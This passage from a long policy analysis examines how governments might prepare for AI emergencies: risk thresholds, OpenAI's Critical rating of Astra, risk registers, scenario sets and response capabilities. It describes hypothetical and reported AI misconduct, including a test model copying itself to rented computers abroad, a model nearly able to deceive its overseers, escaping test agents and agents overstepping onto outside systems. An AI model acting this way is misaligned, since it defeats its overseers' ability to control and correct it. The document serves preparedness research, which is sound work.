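They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. For an attack in several stages, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier stages. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each of five stages, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If the chance at each stage rises to 80 per cent, the attack succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. A moderate improvement at every stage can therefore make an attack about ten times as likely to succeed, which is a reason to set the trigger below complete success.

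The inputs are still weak. Anterola and colleagues estimate the world's yearly losses from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra billion dollars of harm from AI would be too small to detect in totals this uncertain. They describe their figures for attack volumes and success rates as illustrations.

Preparation may also prevent only part of the loss. If an attack would cost 5 billion and the overrides would prevent 40 per cent of that, the avoided loss falls to 2 billion and the required probability rises to 2.5 per cent.

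The rule is harder to apply to irreversible harm. It works on averages, which suits a farmer who can make up for a crop lost to frost over many other winters. A country can't make up for a disaster from which it doesn't recover, so it may reasonably pay for protection at probabilities well below C/L. But if officials put the loss at 50 trillion, the rule justifies a 50-million precaution at one chance in a million. It also justifies nearly every other precaution, including some that conflict, so it no longer helps officials choose between them.

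### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's decision on Astra is a rare publicly documented case of a company applying a threshold it had written well beforehand. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

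After its staff concluded on 6 August 2026 that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses of it as an agent. OpenAI did not confirm the level until 1 September. By then, in tests led by experts, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

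OpenAI nevertheless planned to release the model soon, limiting its most advanced hacking skills to a group of testers. An earlier version of the framework might not have allowed this. Under that version, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if it scored High or lower with safeguards in place. According to The Decoder, the 2025 version instead requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, so a Critical rating is now less restrictive. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. In OpenAI's own tests, which tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also has other safeguards.

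OpenAI also judged its own case, since its management makes the decisions after an internal advisory group gives recommendations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework doesn't state the most risk the company will accept. On 18 August, between the provisional and final findings, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It had good reason, since the summer had shown how dangerous training itself could be, but an outside body could not change its own rules so easily in the middle of a case.

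A smaller rule from the same month is a better model for governments because it specifies a trigger, who must respond, a deadline and a default action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

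### Why company thresholds don't add up to a public one

A government might hope to use the companies' own levels as its trigger. Anterola and colleagues found that these differ too much for outsiders to compare them or check whether a model has crossed one. In cybersecurity, the three main policies look like this:

| Policy | Cyber threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | What the model can do |
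| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | Attacks many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | None |

One model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's previous policy listed cyberattacks but didn't set a definite threshold. Its new policy drops the category, although the company still runs the tests. A government that waited for a "Critical" rating before acting would depend on OpenAI alone to issue it.

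*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that many frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI models instead of with people working without AI. Each release then looks like a small step, even if capabilities have grown a great deal over several releases. Many frameworks also don't specify whether the assumed user is a novice or an expert. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard and a shared way to measure it, which companies could choose to exceed.

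### When a state should act, and who says so

Regulators have so far preferred a number that is easy to check. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a US order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Developers can tell roughly whether a model will cross a threshold before training begins. But the number measures only an input, so it has the same weakness as the old uranium estimates.

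For incidents that may need an international response, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria. An official works through these questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does the law exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control?
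4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The official then escalates the incident, sends an alert or discards it. If the answer to the third question is yes, the official escalates immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues took this rule from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. They tried the criteria on ten incidents and variations of them. The criteria led to escalation for five incidents, an alert for two and no action for three. They worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, and less well for harm that builds up across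 many users. Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

They also criticise fixed numbers in existing law. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a breach that harmed 10,000 people less seriously would not count. EU rules for financial firms use several lower thresholds, such as an incident affecting more than 100,000 clients or lasting over 24 hours.

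Somebody still has to declare that a model or an incident has crossed the threshold. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement on this can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. OpenAI's management decides for its own models, and the NSA's director decides which models the US order on advanced hacking covers. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* would leave national AI safety institutes to decide when AI is too close to loss of control. A reader fairly objected that this gives the institutes the hardest part of the problem, but an institute can more easily rule on one test result than on a phrase like "too close". It makes sense for the institute to certify the result and for a minister to be responsible for the action that follows.

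### A complete threshold

An invented threshold for the waterworks might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| If | A model completes at least 8 of the 10 steps of an attack on a simulated waterworks in 3 of 10 runs |
| Confirmation | A second team repeats the test with its own tools |
| Who declares it | The head of the AI institute, within 30 days of the first result |
| Then | The infrastructure ministry releases 50 million from a reserve, and the waterworks call in signed contracts for overrides and training |
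| Owner | The ministry's most senior official |
| Deadline | Money within 14 days of the declaration, work finished six months later |
| If nobody rules in time | The threshold counts as crossed |
| Override | The minister may stop the action, but must give parliament written reasons within a week |
| Expiry | After 12 months, unless the institute renews it with an updated test |

Setting the threshold at eight steps instead of ten provides the buffer. The second test reduces false alarms, and the expiry date keeps the ministry from relying on a test that every new model passes. If the two teams disagree, the head of the institute still has to rule by day 30.

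This takes about seven and a half months from the first result to the last override, compared with nine for the faster plan described earlier. If a foreign company published a comparable model seven months after the warning, the overrides would be two weeks late instead of two months.

### Fixed triggers or discretion

A fixed trigger saves the weeks that officials would otherwise spend arguing over whether to act. It also makes the promise to act more credible. Suppliers will keep crews available if they know what will release the money, and a minister who wants to delay for political reasons has to do so openly.

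Fixed triggers produce false alarms. The United States could tolerate many false alerts from the network that detected the Soviet test because the usual response was to check the evidence. If each alert had closed a factory, someone would have switched the network off. People can also game fixed triggers. A developer can keep a model just under a computing limit, train it on the test questions or submit a weaker version, and officials can raise the threshold when acting becomes expensive.

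Discretion lets officials act on evidence that no rule foresaw, and they can still act quickly, as they did when they closed American airspace on 11 September 2001. But the danger that day was visible on television. Warnings about AI are more likely to be as easy to doubt as the deserter's story was in 1915.

The choice therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Extra tests, crew training and money from a reserve can follow a warning automatically. A mistaken order to shut down a company's model does far more harm, so a person should decide whether to issue one, but should have a deadline and have to explain any refusal in writing. Neither arrangement helps much with a danger that nobody listed in advance. Karnofsky's partial answer is that some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, protect against many threats, including ones that no one has yet imagined.

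## Planning with scenarios and response capabilities

Many governments use a risk register, a list of threats to the country ranked by likelihood and impact, to decide which dangers to plan for. The British register is a useful example because the government has published much of its method.

### How the British register ranks threats

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the government, it has 95 entries. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5 and its likelihood from 1 (below 0.2 per cent) to 5 (above 25 per cent). A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for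 likelihood. The 2026 edition adds a cyberattack on water infrastructure.

UK officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, but of malicious acts over only the next two, because such threats change faster. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* notes that the limit was once two years for both. Mengesha and colleagues, whose method for AI planning is described later in this section, criticise the two-year limit as if it still applied to every emerging risk.

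The waterworks needs fifteen months to fit manual overrides, so two years' warning is enough. But if a precaution takes three years and officials start only when an attack is expected within two, they will finish a year late. Loss of control fits neither category well. It would get the five-year horizon because nobody intends it, but it could develop as quickly as any malicious threat.

Officials could also leave a risk out of the assessment if its worst case had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years, according to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). (The document gives this as 0.00001 per cent, which is 1 in 10 million.) Some cutoff is necessary, and this one does little harm where officials can estimate the chance. The same guidance let them leave out a risk if there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". This second exclusion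 is a bigger problem for AI capabilities that no system has yet shown.

#### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government separates acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods or terrorist attacks, from chronic risks, which weaken a country over years. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including AI, climate change and resistance to antibiotics. Officials in charge of an acute risk must show how chronic risks affect it, so whoever assesses cyberattacks on waterworks has to consider AI. But an AI system escaping its developer's control would be an acute event, and treating AI only as a chronic risk gives no department the job of planning for it.

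The government's science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026). Including a scenario there shows that officials have thought about it, but not that anyone could respond to it.

### What planning for influenza missed

An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials were right to expect a pandemic, but they planned in detail for only one kind. Mengesha and colleagues, citing the Covid-19 Inquiry's report of July 2024, write that the preparations failed to anticipate people spreading the disease without symptoms, which made the response ineffective. Finding and isolating people who are ill can't stop an infection that is also spread by people who feel well.

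The government has since expanded its approach to include all five routes of transmission. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, describes this change and confirms that the old worst case was based on influenza. The Cabinet Office is also considering using several scenarios for each risk and plans to introduce changes from 2027.

An AI plan could fail in the same way. Suppose a cyber agency prepares for criminals who rent a model from an AI company by planning to ask the company to close their accounts. The plan would work against them but not against criminals who had downloaded an open-weight model. It would also have been useless in the Hugging Face break-in, where the attacking agents belonged to the AI company itself.

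### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners have developed several methods for deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. In scenario planning, they describe a few contrasting futures and ask how a policy would do in each. In robust decision making, developed at the American research institute RAND, they test a proposal against a large number of futures, often on a computer, look for the conditions in which it fails, then change it and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well across the range, even if another plan would do better in the most likely future.

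In the waterworks example, one expert put the chance of an attack at 0.2 per cent and another at 5 per cent, so the cost-loss rule gave opposite answers. Suppose the waterworks also has a cheaper option, which is to spend 15 million on training crews and fitting overrides at the most exposed sites. This would prevent 80 per cent of the loss. The table shows the average total cost of each choice in millions. "Regret" is how much more a choice costs than the best available choice if a given expert is right.

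| Choice | Cost if the chance is 0.2% | Cost if the chance is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 250 | 200 |
| Cheaper package | 17 | 65 | 15 |
| Full overrides | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The cheaper package is close to the best choice under both estimates, though it is not the best under either. A minister can therefore choose it without deciding which expert is right.

An adaptive plan adds steps to be taken later. Planners agree on signposts, which are observable changes that will make them revisit the plan, and keep the more expensive options open until one appears. Dutch flood planners work this way. The waterworks could buy the cheaper package now and the remaining overrides when a model completes 8 of the 10 steps in the simulated attack. Under the threshold described earlier, it would finish the work about seven and a half months after that result. Waiting is therefore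 safe only if attackers are likely to need longer than that to get such a model.

### Scenarios for AI in 2030

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* gave British departments a shared set of five scenarios. The office, which advises ministers on science, developed them with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. Each scenario combines different outcomes for six major uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

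| World | What AI can do by 2030 | Security and control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Defences contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | Much the same as in Slow Burn | Open-weight models nearly match closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Allies share safety standards, and people stay involved in most work |
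| Transformation Economy | Much the same as in Augmented Growth | Systems are generally safe, but people no longer supervise most tasks |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems |

The office gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and it leaves out anything the UK government might do so that departments can add their own policies and see how they would fare. For example, a plan might rely on ordering a developer to switch off its model. In Open Frontier, thousands of people may have copies, so there is nobody to give the order to. In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the leading systems, so a British order would depend on American cooperation. Manual overrides at waterworks would work in both scenarios, because crews can use them whoever owns the model.

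Even in Slow Burn, the mildest scenario in the set, AI systems outperform experts in cybersecurity and write nearly all code. A department that does nothing because it expects AI progress to slow would be unprepared for this scenario.

#### The Ottawa workshop

About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered similar questions in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The hosts were CIGI, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five futures that vary in how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are close to the lead. Three of the futures involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most or all mental tasks.

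| Future | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: AI stays at about its current level | Misuse | Stronger cyber defences and wider adoption |
| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI, short of AGI | People gradually lose their part in decisions | Coordinated regulation and help with economic disruption |
| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast war | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
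| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence: nobody can control it | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

The workshop matched each future to a response, which the British set does not do. Its results also help planners start looking now for tasks where governments may need to limit the use of AI, such as launching nuclear missiles. But most of the suggested responses are aims, such as "international cooperation", with no details about whom an official should call or what to ask for.

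### From scenarios to response capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues try to supply this missing step. They use capability-based planning, which means deciding what a state must be able to do across many scenarios instead of planning for the most likely one. Officials can ask who would notice if a model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would be in charge, and what powers that agency would need, without knowing how probable the event is.

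The team began with four kinds of threat and chose three either-or questions for each.

| Threat | Questions that vary between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many people have the AI capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is that person authorised to use AI this way? Does AI act without human approval? |
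| Biological attack or accident | Does somebody intend it? Is that person authorised? Do few or many have the AI capability? |
| Cyberattack or accident | Does somebody intend it? Do few or many have the AI capability? Does AI act without human approval? |

Three either-or questions give eight combinations. For cyber, "intended, many, no approval" could be criminals letting a downloaded model attack a hospital unsupervised. "Unintended, few, no approval" could be a company's test agents breaking into another firm. Looking for a scenario in every combination makes planners consider cases they might have ignored. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team preferred the more severe ones. The finished library has 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

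They then listed 65 response capabilities, each combining a function and a target. For example, "contain" plus "deployment" means a government can cut off a model people are already using. Raters judge each response capability in each scenario on five points.

| Rating | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| D, deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
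| N, necessary | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| E, effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (hardly at all) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
| X, externalities | What harm would using it do? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years, or falls on people who were in little danger) |

Raters divide each scenario into stages and judge most points at the earliest stage where the need exists, a government acting in good faith would agree to use the response capability, and the capability can reach its target. For a shutdown order in the Hugging Face case, that stage would have come only when OpenAI traced the agents to itself.

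#### The no-regret rule in a small example

A government still has to decide what it wants from its response capabilities. The rule that Mengesha and colleagues call "no-regret" looks for those that help in many futures without doing severe harm. For each response capability, it counts the scenarios s that pass three tests:

no-regret score = |{s : A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". In this invented example, each cell gives effectiveness, then externalities, and a dash means the response capability does not apply.

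| Response capability | Criminals attack waterworks with a downloaded model | Test agents escape from a company | A hosted model helps to make a pathogen | A model copies itself to rented computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named crisis lead with contacts at every developer | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Order to a data centre to stop a model | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Manual overrides at waterworks | 3, 1 | – | – | 2, 1 |

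The crisis lead passes in all four scenarios, while the shutdown order and the overrides each pass in two. The shutdown order hardly helps against criminals who run the model on their own machines, and in the pathogen case it also cuts off hospitals that depend on the same model.

Other rules give different rankings. A "decisive-only" rule requires E = 3 and X ≤ 2, and a "do-no-harm" rule requires E ≥ 2 and X = 1.

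| Response capability | No-regret | Decisive-only | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis lead | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Shutdown order | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Overrides | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The crisis lead helps in all four scenarios but can't resolve any of them alone. The shutdown order can stop the crisis in two of them. Mengesha and colleagues also propose rules for counting only the response capabilities that have no substitute, either in every scenario or only in the worst ones.

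A high score does not make a response capability "no-regret", because the formula counts the scenarios where the capability helps but subtracts nothing for those where it does severe harm. The shutdown order therefore keeps its two points despite the harm to hospitals. The formula also ignores price. X = 1 covers any amount of public money, so a programme costing 10 billion could score as well as a phone list.

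#### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, and gave each of those 13 at most two ratings. They call the results illustrative.

Getting government institutions to act together ("institutional mobilization") and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which institutional mobilization passed in 4 per cent of scenarios and cutting off a deployed model had the highest share, at 32 per cent. If larger studies confirm the general pattern, governments could start working on coordination before they agree on how likely any scenario is. But the result was partly guaranteed from the start, because almost any crisis requires institutions to work together and a rating of 2 is enough to pass.

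Loss of control was the most demanding threat. Some of its scenarios required 12 of the 13 response capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. The team concludes that one gap could defeat the whole response, so a government with most of the capabilities may in effect have no response at all. That seems too strong, given that it depends on a few people's judgements of what is indispensable in events that have never happened. A partial response might still gain time or limit the damage.

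Raters also judged how far a government's improvised response would fall short of what the scenarios called for in the time available. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber. The difference makes sense because health services and cyber agencies already deal with outbreaks and intrusions, while no agency has had to contain a model that resists being shut down.

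Mengesha and colleagues suggest two first steps that require few resources. A government can name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which contacts it already has at AI developers, their suppliers and allied regulators. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19 rather than before them.

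### The British and American lists

Governments already list response capabilities for other emergencies. The UK's National Capabilities Assessment, which covers 23 capabilities, is an internal check of whether the government could cope with the reasonable worst cases in its planning assumptions. In 2026, the Cabinet Office had a red team challenge the assessment for the first time. A parallel programme has asked local emergency planners how well they could handle cyber incidents and water supply interruptions.

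Mengesha and colleagues consider the national assessment the only active way Britain prepares for a sudden AI crisis. The technology department's register makes that doubtful, but they are right that listing risks can't replace testing the response. They found no organisation responsible for working out which response capabilities AI would require across departments.

US officials based the 2007 Target Capabilities List on 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list favoured capabilities that a country needs after an attack. Those scenarios continued to influence the list long after the main threats had changed. An AI library written in 2026 could become outdated much sooner, so Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revise theirs at agreed signposts.

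### Has the judgement only moved?

A sceptic could say that these methods only move the guesswork from how likely each future is to which futures to include. That choice can determine the result. Suppose a third expert joins the waterworks debate and puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, and planners include the estimate without weighing the evidence for it. The cheaper package would then cost 215 million on average, against 50 million for full overrides. Its largest regret rises from 15 to 165 million, so full overrides, with a largest regret of 40 million, become the better choice.

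The published scenario sets all depend on judgements about which futures to include or how to rate them. For its first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations and cut them to 13 by removing any that seemed implausible or inconsistent. Experts then voted for the final five. Only one of the five worlds in the new British set has AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything, while three of the five Canadian futures involve superintelligence. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt to dangerous AI development, compare it with three other courses and give it the lowest or joint-lowest risk in every category. They are open about their position, but others could reasonably have scored the same four courses differently.

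Mengesha and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that giving every scenario equal weight is not neutral, because the results then depend on the mix of scenarios in the library. Their own library leans towards rapid progress. Every scenario in it fits at least two of the five British worlds, which they take as a sign that their results don't depend on one view of the future, but only about 14 per cent of the scenarios are compatible with Slow Burn. Their preference for more severe scenarios probably contributed to this.

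Putting the choices in a table lets others change them and see what happens. If a critic added three more attacks on waterworks to the small example, the overrides would pass in 5 of 7 scenarios and the shutdown order in 2 of 7, although they were level before. The crisis lead would pass in all seven. The choice between overrides and shutdown orders therefore depends heavily on which scenarios are in the library, while the case for a crisis lead does not. A risk register makes this check harder because it reduces each danger to one scenario and two scores. But the check can't reveal a danger that everyone involved has left out.

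### The case for general resilience

People who expect AI to improve slowly have reason to doubt that governments need AI scenarios at all. Preparations for one imagined system could be out of date before they were needed, whereas backup generators, spare staff, water tankers and practised emergency teams would help after a flood or a cyberattack, whether or not the attack involved AI. The UK already prepares for what it calls common consequences, such as the loss of essential services, whatever their cause.

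British ministers make a similar argument without assuming anything about AI. In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the security minister, Angela Eagle, told the House of Lords that planners should not over-elaborate plans and need structures that can adapt quickly. She recalled that during Covid-19, central government estimated that 8,000 or 9,000 people in the Wirral, near Liverpool, would have to shield at home. The true number was three or four times as high, so a more detailed national plan based on that estimate would not have fed them all. Local people set up food kitchens, persuaded supermarkets to donate, and delivered meals.

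The committee's chair pointed out a weakness in this approach. Several witnesses had said that the British system was strong on response and recovery but light on planning and preparation. Adaptable people still need equipment and contacts, which take time to acquire. Slow progress in AI could also make institutions complacent. In its Slow Burn scenario, the Government Office for Science warns that a later breakthrough might surprise them.

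The case for general resilience is strongest where the harm resembles something emergency services already handle. A town without water needs tankers whether a criminal, an AI agent or a burst main cut the supply. But general resilience does much less to stop the cause, which may require tracing an AI agent to its developer or shutting down a model that is copying itself between data centres. Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to monitor and halt AI development is worth building even for people who doubt that AI will escape control, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability. A sceptic can accept that benefit and still object to the cost, or to giving a government such power.

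The pilot's figures give some support for dividing the work if money is short. General services could cover much of the response to cyber and biological threats, while AI specialists handle the few tasks that no existing service performs, such as tracing and containing a model. A government that expects slow progress could begin with named leads and current contacts, which cost little, and use a signpost to decide when to pay for the rest. Legal powers are harder to postpone, because parliament may not have time to pass a law once a crisis begins.

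## Emergency plans: who acts and with what powers

Officials can look for gaps in their legal powers by working through a hypothetical emergency from start to finish and asking, at each step, who would give the order and under what law.

Suppose an American company is testing a new model, and the model copies itself onto four rented computers abroad. One is in Britain and three are in a country with no AI agency. Nobody told the model to do this. The copies have done no damage so far, but their number doubles every 12 hours.

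| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, which may tell the federal testing centre and the NSA | AISI and the NCSC, if somebody tells them |
| Assessment | The testing centre and the NSA for the model, the FBI for any crime | AISI for the model, the NCSC for the networks |
| Escalation | The Super Intelligence Force, then the president | The technology department, then COBR, the government's crisis meeting |
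| Containment | The FBI with a court warrant, the Commerce Department through export controls, the president under emergency laws | Ministers, under the Communications Act 2003 or the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 |
| Recovery | CISA and the owners of affected systems | The NCSC, government departments and the owners |

This allocation is an inference from what each body already does, because no statute in either country assigns such a case to anyone.

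### Detection and assessment

The developer would probably notice first, in its own logs, but the reporting laws might not require it to tell anyone if nobody has been hurt. If the company spends a day checking before it calls the government, the four copies will have become 16. British officials may find out even later, because the firm that owns the British computer has little reason to report a paying customer.

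Officials then have to find out why the copies are running. A thief could be running them, the company could have set up its test badly, or the model could be acting against its instructions. The FBI can get a warrant for an American company's records, but AISI would have to rely on the company to share its logs and a copy of the model voluntarily.

The evidence of an AI emergency might be unclear. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early American study, examines how well the federal government could detect and respond to three threats: loss of control of an AI, foreign theft of model weights, and users bypassing a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, a model speeds up its developer's research tenfold, and the managers keep using it because they fear a less careful competitor. Tests suggest that the model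 is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. Its everyday behaviour looks helpful, and the evaluators do not think they could tell if it were lying. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact.

An official who waited for proof of what a model was trying to do might never get it. The number of unauthorised copies is easier to establish, so it would be a better trigger for the next step.

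Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, and several now have a partial counterpart.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with employees of AI companies | A White House task force is in dialogue with the companies |
| A hotline staffed by people trained in AI emergencies | The task force is developing protocols for early warnings |
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 |
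| An AI emergency unit | The task force has a term of 120 days |
| Response plans with agreed triggers | A classified threshold exists for hacking skill |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | The task force has three committees, and the Justice Department has a task force of its own |

Most of these counterparts are temporary or voluntary. The study also makes assumptions that some researchers dispute, for example that AI could rapidly speed up its own development and that developers may be unable to control an AI agent's goals. Wasil and colleagues accept that the threats would be considerably less likely if all their assumptions were false, but argue that a government should prepare for plausible threats as well as certain ones.

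### Escalation and the Super Intelligence Force

After another day of assessment, there are 64 copies, and a senior official has to decide whether the situation is a national emergency. In Washington, the news would probably go to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, as STL.News describes in *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The Force reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Some accounts confuse this announcement with Executive Order 14434, a separate decision of 29 September that changed the government's term for AI.

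The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how roles are divided.

| Leader | Usual job | Job in the Force |
|---|---|---|
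| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair, and joint head of work on the companies' voluntary accord |
| Emil Michael | Head of technology at the Pentagon | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |

The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last would cover the invented case.

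Michael's committee would matter most in the first hours. Its tasks include designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). But the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't order a company or a data centre to do anything. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing. Those bodies mostly act after the event, so a lawsuit would come too late to stop the 64 copies.

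The government responded to an incident over the summer without such a power. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A request like that works when the company can still control its agents, but in the invented case the developer may be willing to stop the copies and still unable to do so.

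The administration has sent mixed signals about compulsory rules. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reported that Clayton's office wanted voluntary standards instead of federal mandates. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Two days later, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also raises the question of compulsory rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

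Later steps have added coordination but no new power over a running model. A Justice Department memo of 13 October, made public on 5 November, set up a task force to organise AI prosecutions and act as the department's contact with the Force. Prosecutors should tell the task force about AI investigations when it asks, according to *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Reuters reported that the companies in the accord have also agreed to announce, by 31 December, controls meant to stop their models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways". These controls might prevent the invented case, but if they failed in March 2027, the Force's term would already have ended unless Trump had extended it.

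In London, ministers and officials would meet in COBR, usually chaired by the prime minister or the lead department's minister. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so a minister would still need statutory power to carry out the decision. The technology department keeps the government's register of AI risks, but the Home Office deals with computer crime and the Cabinet Office coordinates emergencies. Deciding which of them leads could easily take a day, and by then there would be 256 copies.

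### Containment at home and abroad

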